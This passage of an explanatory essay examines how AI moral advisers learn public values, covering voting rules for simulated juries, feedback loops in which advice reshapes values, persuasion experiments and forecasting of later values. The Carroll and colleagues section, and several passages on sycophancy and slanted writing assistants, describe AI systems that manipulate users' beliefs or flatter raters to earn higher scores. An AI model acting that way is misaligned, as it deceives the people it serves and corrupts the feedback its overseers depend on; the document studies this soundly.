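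Freedman then drew 200 random juries of 30 from each century, and 200 mixed juries with ten jurors from each century. On women's rights, sixteenth-century juries most often chose a refusal. Twentieth-century juries usually chose to give women the vote because they had earned it through war work, and twenty-first-century juries chose equal rights without conditions.

Those results look plausible, but Freedman acknowledges that the winners within each century largely follow from the values she assigned. A question about witchcraft shows how artificial the jurors are. The answer that won most often among the simulated twentieth-century juries called on the state to punish witches. The jurors had weights for purity and authority but no beliefs about whether witchcraft exists, and few people who value purity would punish a crime they consider impossible.

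### The effect of the voting rule

Freedman compared four voting rules. Plurality chooses the answer with the most first-place votes. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each juror's next choice. The Borda count gives an answer more points the higher each juror ranks it. Copeland's method compares the answers in pairs and picks the one that wins the most comparisons.

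Nine jurors deciding what to tell the manager could produce three different winners, depending on how their votes are counted. Four rank saying nothing first, telling the staff second and getting everyone's consent third. Three have the reverse order. The other two rank telling the staff first, getting consent second and saying nothing third.

| Voting rule | Count | Advice to the manager |
|---|---|---|
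| Plurality | Silence 4, consent 3, telling 2 | Say nothing |
| Instant runoff | Telling drops out, then consent beats silence 5–4 | Get everyone's consent |
| Borda | Telling 11, silence 8, consent 8 | Tell the staff |
| Copeland | Telling beats silence 5–4 and consent 6–3 | Tell the staff |

Nobody ranks "tell the staff" last, but the fewest people rank it first, so it wins only under rules that count lower rankings from the start.

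In Freedman's simulation, the most frequent winner was the same under all four voting rules in seven of the nine cases with jurors from one century, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. On women's rights, the mixed jury usually refused to extend the vote under plurality and instant runoff, but usually extended it under Borda and Copeland. The choice of rule can therefore reverse the advice when a jury is divided, as a real public often is. The simulation used only three questions and hand-set values, so it can't show how often the rule would matter in practice.

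Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an existing answer doesn't change the result. Language models often write several similar answers, which would split their supporters' votes under plurality. But no voting rule has every desirable property. Companies can't avoid choosing a rule by pooling everyone's comparisons, because ordinary training on pooled comparisons implicitly applies the Borda count, according to a proof Freedman cites. With an explicit jury, outsiders can at least see which rule the company chose and check what results other rules would have given.

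### The three-part error bound

A jury can keep up with changes in the public's values only if the company keeps replacing its members. Freedman proposes a sliding window, in which the company recruits the same number of people each period and keeps only those from the latest *w* periods. She derives a limit on how much the jury's values can differ from the public's.

Doubling all of a juror's weights doesn't change her rankings, so Freedman represents each juror by the direction of her weights, as an arrow of length 1. The distance between two jurors is the distance between the tips of their arrows, which ranges from 0 for identical values to 2 for opposite ones. For two groups, she uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's arrows, rather than its survey answers, would have to move to match the other's.

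The derivation goes from the jury to the public in steps. The actual jury consists of estimated values, which differ from the same jurors' true values because each person made only a few comparisons. The jurors' true values differ from those of the populations they came from, because any sample is imperfect. Those populations, averaged over the window, differ from today's public because values have since moved. A direct route is never longer than a detour, so the total distance can't exceed the sum of the steps:

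total error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + staleness

To limit the staleness, suppose that the public's values move by at most *d* per period. People recruited in the current period come from today's public, so their staleness is 0. Those from one period ago come from a public at most *d* away, and those from the oldest period in the window from one at most (*w* − 1)*d* away. The company recruits equally in every period, so the average is

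staleness ≤ (0 + *d* + 2*d* + … + (*w* − 1)*d*) / *w* = (*w* − 1)*d*/2

With a window of five periods and a drift of 0.02 per period, the five limits are 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their average is 0.04, which matches 4 × 0.02 / 2. On a scale that runs to 2, this error is small, equivalent to turning every arrow by a little over two degrees.

A window of one period would remove the staleness altogether but leave only a fifth as many jurors. With six bases, Freedman expects the sampling error to shrink very slowly as the jury grows, roughly in proportion to the fifth root of its size. Keeping a fifth of the jurors would therefore increase the sampling error by about 38%, and halving it would take about 32 times as many. If the sampling error happened to be 0.20 with a five-period window, the two errors would add up as follows:

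| Window | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 periods | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 10 periods | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The five-period window is the best of these. If values moved by 0.05 per period, the five-period window would have a staleness of 0.10 and a total error of 0.30, so the one-period window would be better. A company could also keep a short window and recruit more people in each period, but this would be expensive because the sampling error shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of people.

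The formula assumes that new jurors start voting in the same period they make their comparisons. If the company took two more periods to add them, the limit on staleness would rise by 2*d*, doubling it from 0.04 to 0.08 in the first example. Even a jury whose values are very close to the public's could choose a different answer if the public prefers its answer by only a narrow margin.

### A concern the fixed bases can't express

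The bound also omits the error from any part of a person's values that the fixed bases can't express, because Freedman measures each person's values by the weights on those bases that best approximate them.

Suppose people come to care about controlling recordings of their own voices, and this concern isn't among the six bases. The manager will announce her recording in any case, but must choose between deleting the file after a week and letting the software company keep it to train its products. If both answers get the same ratings for care, equality and the other bases, every juror scores them equally, whatever weights the juror has. The model then predicts a 50–50 split, even if 90% of people want the file deleted. Recruiting a thousand new jurors wouldn't help, nor would eliminating all estimation error, sampling error and staleness, because jurors would still score the answers on the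 same six bases.

It could be worse if a new concern partly overlapped with an existing one, because the system would seem to adapt. Suppose instead that deleting the file scores one point higher on care, and that 70% of new people prefer it because they want control over their voices. The best fit to those choices alone is a weight of about 0.85 on care. The jury now predicts the answers to this question correctly, but only because the model represents the wish for control as care. If the manager later asks whether she should secretly read employees' messages for signs of distress, saying yes might also score highly on care. The new jurors would then tend to support it, although the people they represent would probably be among its strongest opponents.

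Bases learned from a large and varied set of comparisons might express more than Freedman's six, but they could only capture differences that appeared in the original data. The new jurors also answer questions drawn from that data, so if none of the old questions involved voice recordings, the update would collect no judgments about them.

A company could look for this problem by asking new people new questions and checking how well their fitted weights predict the answers. Random slips make predictions worse on close questions, but they can't explain a forecast of 50% on a question where nearly everyone agrees. A gap like that would mean the system needs a new basis. To add one, the company would have to collect new comparisons and learn the bases again, which is the expensive step the method tries to avoid.

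## When advice changes the values it is learned from

People who consult an AI moral adviser may change their minds because of its answers. If the company then trains the adviser on their new opinions, the adviser learns partly from its own earlier advice. Recruiting new jurors, weighting recent answers and looking up current norms all measure the public's values without accounting for this influence.

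### How the loop works

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a loop between people and language models. Companies train the models on what people write and do, people who use the models then write and act differently, and companies train the next models on the result. Großmann calls the effect on values "performative target shift", because using a system changes the values by which people judge it.

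A related problem, model collapse, arises when companies train models on machine-written text and the models gradually lose information about how people write. Companies can limit this by filtering out machine-written text or paying people for new writing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that neither step breaks the feedback loop between advice and values, because someone who writes every word herself may still have got her opinion from a chatbot.

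In the recording example, suppose an adviser with old data tells thousands of managers that most people accept silent recording. The managers stop announcing that they are recording, and employees who dislike the practice may come to accept it because nobody else seems to mind. The next survey could then find that most people do accept it, although this was false when the managers first heard it.

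The loop can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that most people accept silent recording and that most object. One survey then makes majority acceptance three times as likely as majority objection, a probability of 75%. Two users hear about the survey from the chatbot and repeat it online. If the company counts each repetition as a new survey, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and then 27 to 1, or 96%, although nobody has collected new data.

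In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to use a record of where each report came from. After the same evidence had been relayed eight times, the models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than with ordinary training. But the method needs that record, and nobody has one for an employee whose opinion draws on both her own experience and a chatbot's answer she has forgotten.

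### The DeepMind model

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the loop into equations. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Their simulation places everyone's values on 60 scales, but a single scale is enough to explain it:

- *V* is the user's values.
- *M* is the assistant's value model, its estimate of *V*.
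- *E* is the environment, represented by the values that would serve people best in current conditions.

At each step, the assistant closes part of the gap between its estimate and the user's values:

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. The user moves towards both the assistant's estimate and the environment:

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

α is the assistant's influence, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. Because *M* is an average of her past values, the assistant pulls her back towards what she used to think. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the values of people she knows. If everyone faces the same environment, that social pull doesn't affect the population's average.

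Now let the environment move by a constant amount *v* at every step. *V* and *M* eventually move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For *M* to move by *v*, λ(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the assistant trails the user by

*V* − *M* = *v*/λ

The assistant therefore pulls the user back by α*v*/λ at every step. To move forward by *v* all the same, she needs a pull of *v* + α*v*/λ from the environment. Dividing by *w* gives her own lag:

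*E* − *V* = *v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*

Without an assistant, α is 0 and she trails by *v*/*w*. In the simulation's default settings, *v* is 0.002, *w* is 0.05, and α and λ are both 0.1. The table shows the lags for these settings and for other learning rates:

| Assistant | User's lag | The same lag in steps | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 20 | – |
| Learning rate 1 | 0.044 | 22 | 0.046 |
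| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.44 | 220 | 0.64 |

The default assistant doubles the user's lag. An assistant that replaces its whole estimate at every step increases the lag by only a tenth, because it pulls her back no further than the values she held one step earlier.

The gap between assistant and user, *v*/λ, doesn't depend on the assistant's influence, α. If α rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the user would trail the environment by 0.4 instead of 0.08, but the assistant would still trail the user by only 0.02. A company that checks its value model against a survey measures only the gap between assistant and user, so it could score very well while its product kept people's values far behind the conditions they live in.

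An assistant can also slow its user down by shaping what she learns about the environment. In an extension of the model, part of this information reflects the assistant's old estimate of her values. If half of it does, the lag in the default case rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

### Sudden changes and value lock-in

Right after an abrupt change in conditions, such as the arrival of a new technology, the assistant's estimate still reflects the old conditions, so it pulls the user back toward them just when she has most to learn. According to the equations, the gap between the user and the new environment halves every 14 steps without an assistant. With one, after a short initial phase, the gap halves about every 32 steps at an influence of 0.1 and every 89 steps at an influence of 0.5. Raising the learning rate to 1 reduces the halving time at an influence of 0.1 to about 15 steps.

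Tomašev and colleagues prove that their system always settles, so in a stable environment even a strongly influenced population would eventually catch up after an extreme shock. They describe such a population as trapped, but their simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. Under their equations with the default learning rates, 37% of the gap remains at that point for an influence of 0.5, and 6% for an influence of 0.1.

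In the basic model, then, value lock-in means that users' values recover slowly, not that they stop changing permanently. When the environment changes steadily, users' values change as fast as they would without assistants, but later.

The rate of change itself falls when the environment depends on people's values. Laws and workplace rules, for example, respond to public opinion, so a public that changes late also delays its institutions. If κ is how quickly institutions follow the public, everything moves at

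speed = *v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals *w*, society changes half as fast as the outside pressure without assistants, and a third as fast with the default ones. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

### The trust trap

People might escape if they noticed that an assistant was out of date and stopped using it. In the model, though, their willingness to use it depends only on how well it matches them:

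probability of use = exp(−5*d*²)

*d* is the gap between user and assistant, and exp(*x*) is e raised to the power *x*. With the default gap of 0.02, users consult the assistant 99.8% of the time, however far they and the assistant have fallen behind. The paper calls this a "trust trap".

Sycophancy makes it harder to notice that an assistant is outdated. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gap is 0.2 and use falls to 82%. If sycophancy hides nine-tenths of the gap's effect, use is 98%. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model confirms what a user already believes, so she never receives the feedback that would correct her.

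The trap is plausible, but the basic equations don't fully include it. In them, the assistant's influence on the user is the same whether she consults it constantly or has stopped using it, because the probability of use affects only the calculation of how well she does. Influence would have to depend on use for the model to show that sycophancy prolongs lock-in.

### The model's assumptions

The researchers call α "alignment strength", which makes the main result sound like an argument against alignment. They acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α stands for the assistant's influence on the user. An assistant could represent the user's values accurately and have little effect on them, and in the equations that combination does almost no harm.

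The model also assumes that people's values should match their environment. If a government gradually punished people for valuing privacy, the values that served them best would include indifference to surveillance, and an assistant that slowed their adjustment would protect them. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model can't distinguish a harmful change from a beneficial one.

That limits the proposed remedy, which is to reduce the assistant's influence and raise its learning rate whenever the user falls behind the environment. To apply it, a company would first have to know where people's values ought to be, and if it knew that, it would have little need to learn values from the public.

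A more serious omission for a moral adviser is that the assistant never offers a new reason. It only repeats the user's earlier values to her, whereas a real adviser might tell a manager how long the software stores her employees' voice data. Such information would raise *w*, the rate at which she learns. If the default assistant doubled *w* to 0.1, her lag would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, the same as with no assistant. If it raised *w* further, her lag would be smaller with the assistant than without it. The claim that influence always holds people back therefore depends on the assumption that the assistant teaches them nothing new.

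Personal assistants are also a poor match for a chatbot that follows its maker's principles. The paper's appendix adds a fixed set of company values, which pull every user towards the same point. Suppose two groups live in conditions that suit values of +1 and −1, and the company's values are at 0. If the assistant gives the company's values as much weight as the user's, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never meet. Unlike the lag behind a shock, this pull doesn't fade when conditions stop changing.

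### The Lock-in Hypothesis

A shared adviser can spread each person's opinion to everyone else. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model. In the model, many users estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations, which contain random errors. Each user reports her overall belief to the adviser, which combines the reports and sends the result to everyone. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own beliefs.

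Let *a* be the weight the adviser gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives to the adviser's, with 1 meaning as much as her own. The group locks in a false belief if

number of users × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1. If the product is 0.9, old opinions lose a tenth of their weight on each round trip, so their influence fades and the group converges on the truth. Old opinions instead gain a tenth in weight on each round trip if the product is 1.1. New observations add evidence much more slowly, so the earliest errors come to outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

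Whether having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the adviser combines their reports. If it takes an average, each user's weight is 1 divided by the number of users, so the product is *b*. Lock-in would then require people to trust the adviser more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each member of a larger group. Their model also assumes a true answer that people can observe, so it applies fairly directly to how many employees object to recording, but much less directly to whether recording is wrong.

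They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions on one of four topics, such as population decline. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On every topic, their opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and real people might trust it less.

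The team measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages across about 838,000 real conversations from WildChat. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, which fits the idea that retraining on users' data narrows what users talk about. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, all six measures of variety showed a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

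Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Variety of ideas is also an indirect measure of lock-in. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate use many of the same concepts, so messages could become more alike in subject while opinions stayed just as divided.

### Rewards for changing people

In the loop described so far, assistants hold people back or amplify their errors as a side effect. Training can also reward a system for changing its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would score the first exposure at −100. But that exposure would make him a believer, and he would then score each further one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises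 the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will make him a conspiracy theorist.

Judging everything by Bob's original values protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a believer when the developers learn his values, the system will work to keep him one, even if he begins to doubt. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will tell the developers each time that he wants more of the same. Even a company that updates its value model every month with flawless surveys could therefore keep confirming values that its own product had fixed in place.

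A system that considers only its next answer can't plan to change anyone over weeks, but it can still earn a high rating immediately by flattering or misleading the user. Carroll and colleagues see a version of this problem in ordinary fine-tuning on human feedback. People rate an answer after reading it, so the system can raise its score either by improving the answer or by persuading the reader that it is good.

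### Experiments on people's views

AI can shift opinions, at least when someone instructs it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

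This is evidence against the DeepMind model's assumption that an assistant adds nothing new. Supplying information persuaded people most, while instructing the AI models to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than a simple instruction. But the techniques that made the AI models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate, so users may learn faster from AI and also learn more that is false.

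In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the top two candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The models changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

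People may not notice subtler influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, asked 2,582 people to write about public issues while a writing assistant suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Warning them about the assistant's bias beforehand didn't prevent this, and telling them afterwards didn't undo it.

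Moral judgements can change in the same way. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot that was secretly arguing with participants seemed to them about as convincing as one that made neutral conversation. The arguments changed their ratings of how immoral an act was, but their views on how severely to punish it changed little and inconsistently. The researchers report that the effect grew over two weeks, although the ratings at the end didn't differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

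People's trust in a chatbot affects how much it influences them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Merely noticing a bias seems to protect people less. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan models changed how people divided a budget, even when the change went against their own politics. Recognising the bias did little to reduce this effect.

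Most of these systems had instructions to persuade or a deliberate slant. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, ordinary ChatGPT had no detectable effect on donations. Nobody has yet measured the influence of everyday moral advice well enough to say whether the DeepMind model's value of 0.1 is realistic. The experiments also test only how AI influences people. One of ProgressGym's tests simulates the complete loop, but no experiment has trained a new model on people's altered opinions and then measured how that model affects the public.

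AI companies could do much of this themselves by giving randomly chosen users different versions of an adviser and comparing their opinions months later. The comparison would miss part of the effect, because people talk to one another. An employee who has never used the adviser may be influenced by a manager who consults it every day.

### When influence is legitimate

A company that finds its adviser has changed people's values still has to decide whether the adviser should learn from the changed values. Ignoring every such change would be a mistake, because an adviser can also change people's minds by telling them something true and relevant.

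Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal in which people consider the evidence for a range of views and yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". This requires reliable information about many positions, so an adviser falls short if it invents a statistic or gives only the true facts that favour one side. The writing assistant also falls short, because people who don't know they are being given an argument can't weigh it.

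Asking people whether they approve of having changed can mislead. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his change, though his earlier self would object. Relying on the earlier self's judgement has its own problem, because people also object to changes that turn out to be improvements. Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter test, "unambiguous desirability". A system passes only if every version of the person that it could bring about would find the results at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This would protect Bob from being turned into a conspiracy theorist, but it can rule out nearly everything an adviser might do. For example, a manager who sees no harm in spying on her staff would prefer an adviser that never raised the subject, so an adviser that changed her mind could fail the test.

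They also point out that the same numbers can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one. If the −100 and +100 were the approval scores of someone who dreads exercise until she takes it up, few people would call the system manipulative. The company can't tell from approval scores alone which influences are acceptable, so it has to judge how the adviser influenced the user, such as whether it told the truth and whether the user could see and question what it was doing.

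A company that defends its advice by citing public acceptance has a particular reason to care how its adviser influences people. It can't rely on acceptance that the adviser won through false claims or hidden influence, because the company would then be partly responsible for producing the acceptance it cites.

The company could tell a sample of users how the adviser had influenced them, correct any errors and ask for their opinions again, but their answers might still reflect the influence. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues found that people kept their shifted attitudes after learning about the bias. It would be safer to keep hidden slants out of the advice than to try to remove their effects from the data later.

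## Following current values or anticipating later ones

A model of society's current values would contain every moral mistake that most people make, even if the company surveyed people constantly, updated the model every day and kept its adviser from influencing anyone. An accurate adviser in a society that accepted slavery would have reported that slavery was acceptable. Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment has the same limit.

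Tracking is the policy of keeping a value model as close as possible to what people value now. The main objection to it is that AI systems should anticipate later values instead. Some critics want AI systems to work out what people would value if they knew more. Others want them to learn from history how morals change, or to forecast the answers to future surveys.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

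The best-known alternative to tracking current values comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asked what goal to give a future machine far more capable than any person. He wanted it to act on what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Moral questions can take the extrapolation much further from what a person now believes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the difficulty of explaining the result to the person's present self, "spread" for uncertainty about the result, and "muddle" for self-contradiction in it. The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes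 strongly agreed. It would consider the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as how many people held them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, imagines the ancient Greeks building such a machine. If they had given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. They would have needed a procedure that could correct mistakes they didn't know they were making, and Yudkowsky thinks we are in the same position.

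The procedure would use detailed models of individual minds rather than a forecast of public opinion, as Yudkowsky explained when asked whether he meant to extend historical trends. Arbital adds that an AI system can't just predict what people will think in a thousand years, because the system would affect the answer and because people's values might go badly wrong in the meantime. A change counts as an improvement if it would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. In the recording example, increased opposition would count if it arose because employees discovered the performance reviews, but probably not if it arose because of a television drama.

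*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that this approach treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. Two well-informed people may simply disagree. Arbital answers that the machine should leave alone any matter on which people's extrapolated wishes conflict. That avoids imposing one side's values, but the method would then offer no guidance on the questions that divide people most deeply.

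Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and according to Arbital it is far too difficult a target for the first very capable AI system. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose something similar but more modest. They plan to correct judgements about kidney allocation for ignorance, confusion and bias, which limits the task to one decision and to errors that researchers can test for.

### ProgressGym

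In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose "progress alignment", which means training AI systems to learn from history how moral progress happens and to continue it. Because they could not survey people from past centuries, they built language models to represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents and other texts dating from 1221 to 2022. A language model corrected scanning errors and put older English into modern English. For each century, the researchers further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts, producing 18 models. They then taught the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 example conversations that expressed no moral opinion and could have taken place at any time in the past millennium. When someone asked about God and the king,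 the thirteenth-century model replied that the king answers to God, while the twenty-first-century model replied that it depends on the culture and religion.

A set of 5,104 questions measures each model on 19 aspects of morality and worldview, such as its willingness to deceive and its respect for authority. The researchers compare two models by the similarity of their 19 scores, where 1 means an identical pattern. An AI system then moves through history one century at a time, learning from the stand-ins' preferences, and faces one of three tasks:

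| Task | What the AI system has to do | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Match the current century's stand-in | 8 |
| Predict | Match the stand-ins of later centuries | 45 |
| Co-evolve | Influence a stand-in without holding it back | 45 |

The predict task favors AI systems that resemble later centuries. For each century, the score includes the system's best match with any stand-in from that century or later, so a system that resembles the twenty-first century earns full credit every time. One that resembles the thirteenth century earns full credit only for that century.

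In the co-evolve task, the researchers train a simulated person on the next century's answers, to represent the passage of history, and then on the AI system's answers, to represent its influence. They score how far the simulated person has progressed. In the formal description, the AI system then learns from this altered person, but in the published pseudocode it learns from the original historical models. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the AI system never learned from a person it had influenced.

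### From 40% and 50% to 60%

Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of method. "Lifelong" methods repeat ordinary training on each century's preferences in turn, while "extrapolative" methods estimate a later century's preferences and then train on those.

Suppose that 40% of people objected to a practice in one survey and 50% in the next. A lifelong method trains the system on the 50%. A linear extrapolation assumes that the next change will equal the last one:

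next = latest + (latest − previous) = 50 + (50 − 40) = 60%

The paper numbers its extrapolations by order, but its definitions of order differ by one. In the main theorem's formula, order 1 is a straight line and gives 60%. In another definition, order 1 sets the change between surveys to zero, which would only repeat the 50%. A footnote equates the lifelong method with order 0, so order 1 is probably the straight line and order 2 a curve that also continues any acceleration.

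Extrapolation magnifies errors in the data. If each survey had 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of about three points, the margin for the projected 60% would be about seven, even if opinion moved in a straight line. The effect is larger in ProgressGym because each stand-in gives one preference per question, recorded as −1 or +1. If the preference changes from −1 to +1, a straight line predicts 3, so the training program includes that comparison three times. A chance reversal would therefore count three times as much as a preference that never changed.

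### Results and failures

The researchers combined each method with two kinds of training, one using a reward model and the other using DPO. In each century, they either continued training the previous century's AI system or started again from the original one. The scores for the first two tasks were:

| Method | Starting point | Follow, reward model | Follow, DPO | Predict, reward model | Predict, DPO |
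|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Previous system | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong | Original system | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Order 1, one century ahead | Previous system | 0.6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Order 1, one century ahead | Original system | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Order 2, two centuries ahead | Previous system | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Order 2, two centuries ahead | Original system | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

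A method that made no predictions scored highest on prediction. With DPO, tracking did slightly better than extrapolation on both tasks. Extrapolation did better with a reward model, but mainly when training started from the original system each time.

The very low scores may reflect damage from repeated training rather than bad values. Training sometimes left a system unable to follow instructions, and the researchers gave it zero for any century in which they couldn't get meaningful answers. On the co-evolve task, both extrapolative methods failed completely with a reward model. With DPO, order 2 scored 39.0 and order 1 scored 36.5. The lifelong method scored 36.7 with DPO and 38.6 with a reward model, so the best extrapolation beat the best tracking by less than half a point out of 45.

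Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They ran the tests only on the smaller models, and they acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical values poorly. All nine centuries looked much alike on basic moral concerns. If the stand-ins barely differ, a system can score well on prediction by hardly changing, which may be why the DPO scores are so close.

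### Newer historical models

Llama 3 had already learned from a vast amount of modern writing before its training on medieval texts, so its thirteenth-century version may still reflect modern attitudes. Researchers have since built models without modern training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a data cutoff of 1913. Even the examples used to train it to follow instructions came from historical documents. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses Talkie, a larger model trained on English text published before 1930, and warns that asking a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work.

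These would be cleaner stand-ins, but a test of moral change needs a series of them from different dates, and old text is scarce. They also don't solve the problem of whose values the texts record. ProgressGym's documents are almost entirely in English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends historical modelling to Classical Chinese, which could show whether a pattern of moral change is found only in English-speaking countries. But as *Chronologic* (2026) cautions, a model of surviving texts may not capture how their writers thought, and the written record is a biased sample of what people did.

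### Forecasting the General Social Survey

Opinion surveys cover a much shorter period than ProgressGym, but they record real people's answers. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) used the General Social Survey, which has run in the United States since 1972. He gave language models the results up to a certain year, asked them to predict the results for a later year and compared their predictions with the actual figures.

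OpenAI's GPT-3.5 predicted how people would answer 16 questions in 2024, using data ending in 2010. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 questions, although his table marks two as wrong. The model usually underestimated large changes. For example, it predicted that 46% would support a right to abortion for any reason, but the actual figure was 60%.

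The model may have already seen some of the answers. Its training data ended in September 2021, so it could have read about the 2018 survey and known how answers changed over more than half of the period from 2010 to 2024. It doesn't seem to have used this much. On the five of these questions for which Ghenis also reports 2018 figures, repeating those figures would have missed the 2024 results by an average of 4.6 points, while the model missed by 9.8.

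Ghenis's cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. Given that history, GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 55%.

| Forecast for 2024 | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
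| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 points |
| Straight line from 2018 and 2021 | 67% | 12 points |
| No change since 2021 | 62% | 7 points |

The survey had moved from in-person interviews to mainly online answers, and people may be more candid online. That can't easily explain the whole reversal, because the share was still 61% in 2022, when the survey was already mostly online. Ghenis thinks the reversal may be a temporary effect of a polarised election year.

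*Backlash of Homophobia?* gives two reasons to expect the longer-term liberal trend to continue: people have tended to extend moral concern to wider groups, and younger, more accepting generations replace older ones. But between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by ten points among people under 30. They were still far more accepting than people over 65, at 69% compared with 45%. Generational replacement could therefore raise the average again, but only if acceptance among young people stops falling.

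Support for abortion rights rose over the same three years, so a forecaster can't assume that all attitudes move in a liberal direction at once. GPT-4o's forecast ranges were also too narrow. Across 17 questions, its 80% ranges contained the true answer only 59% of the time.

Ghenis suggests forecasting what people would value under better conditions, such as material security and time to deliberate, rather than what they will value in a particular year. As a rough guide, he compares income groups. Among the richest quarter, 67% accepted same-sex relations, against 43% of the poorest. This comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea, but being richer isn't the same as being better informed. Richer people also differ in education and where they live, and Ghenis accepts that the gap doesn't show that money changes anyone's values.

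### From a forecast to advice

Even with a perfect forecast of society's later values, going from "people will value this" to "the adviser should recommend this now" requires a moral premise, as it does with current values. Which premise is needed depends on how the adviser uses the forecast.

The step is easiest to justify when people's values are among the facts a decision has to take into account. If the manager deletes her recording after a week, only her staff's present attitudes matter, but if the company will keep their voices on file for four years, she should care that more of them will probably object by then. She can use the forecast to judge a consequence of her decision without believing that the later view is wiser.

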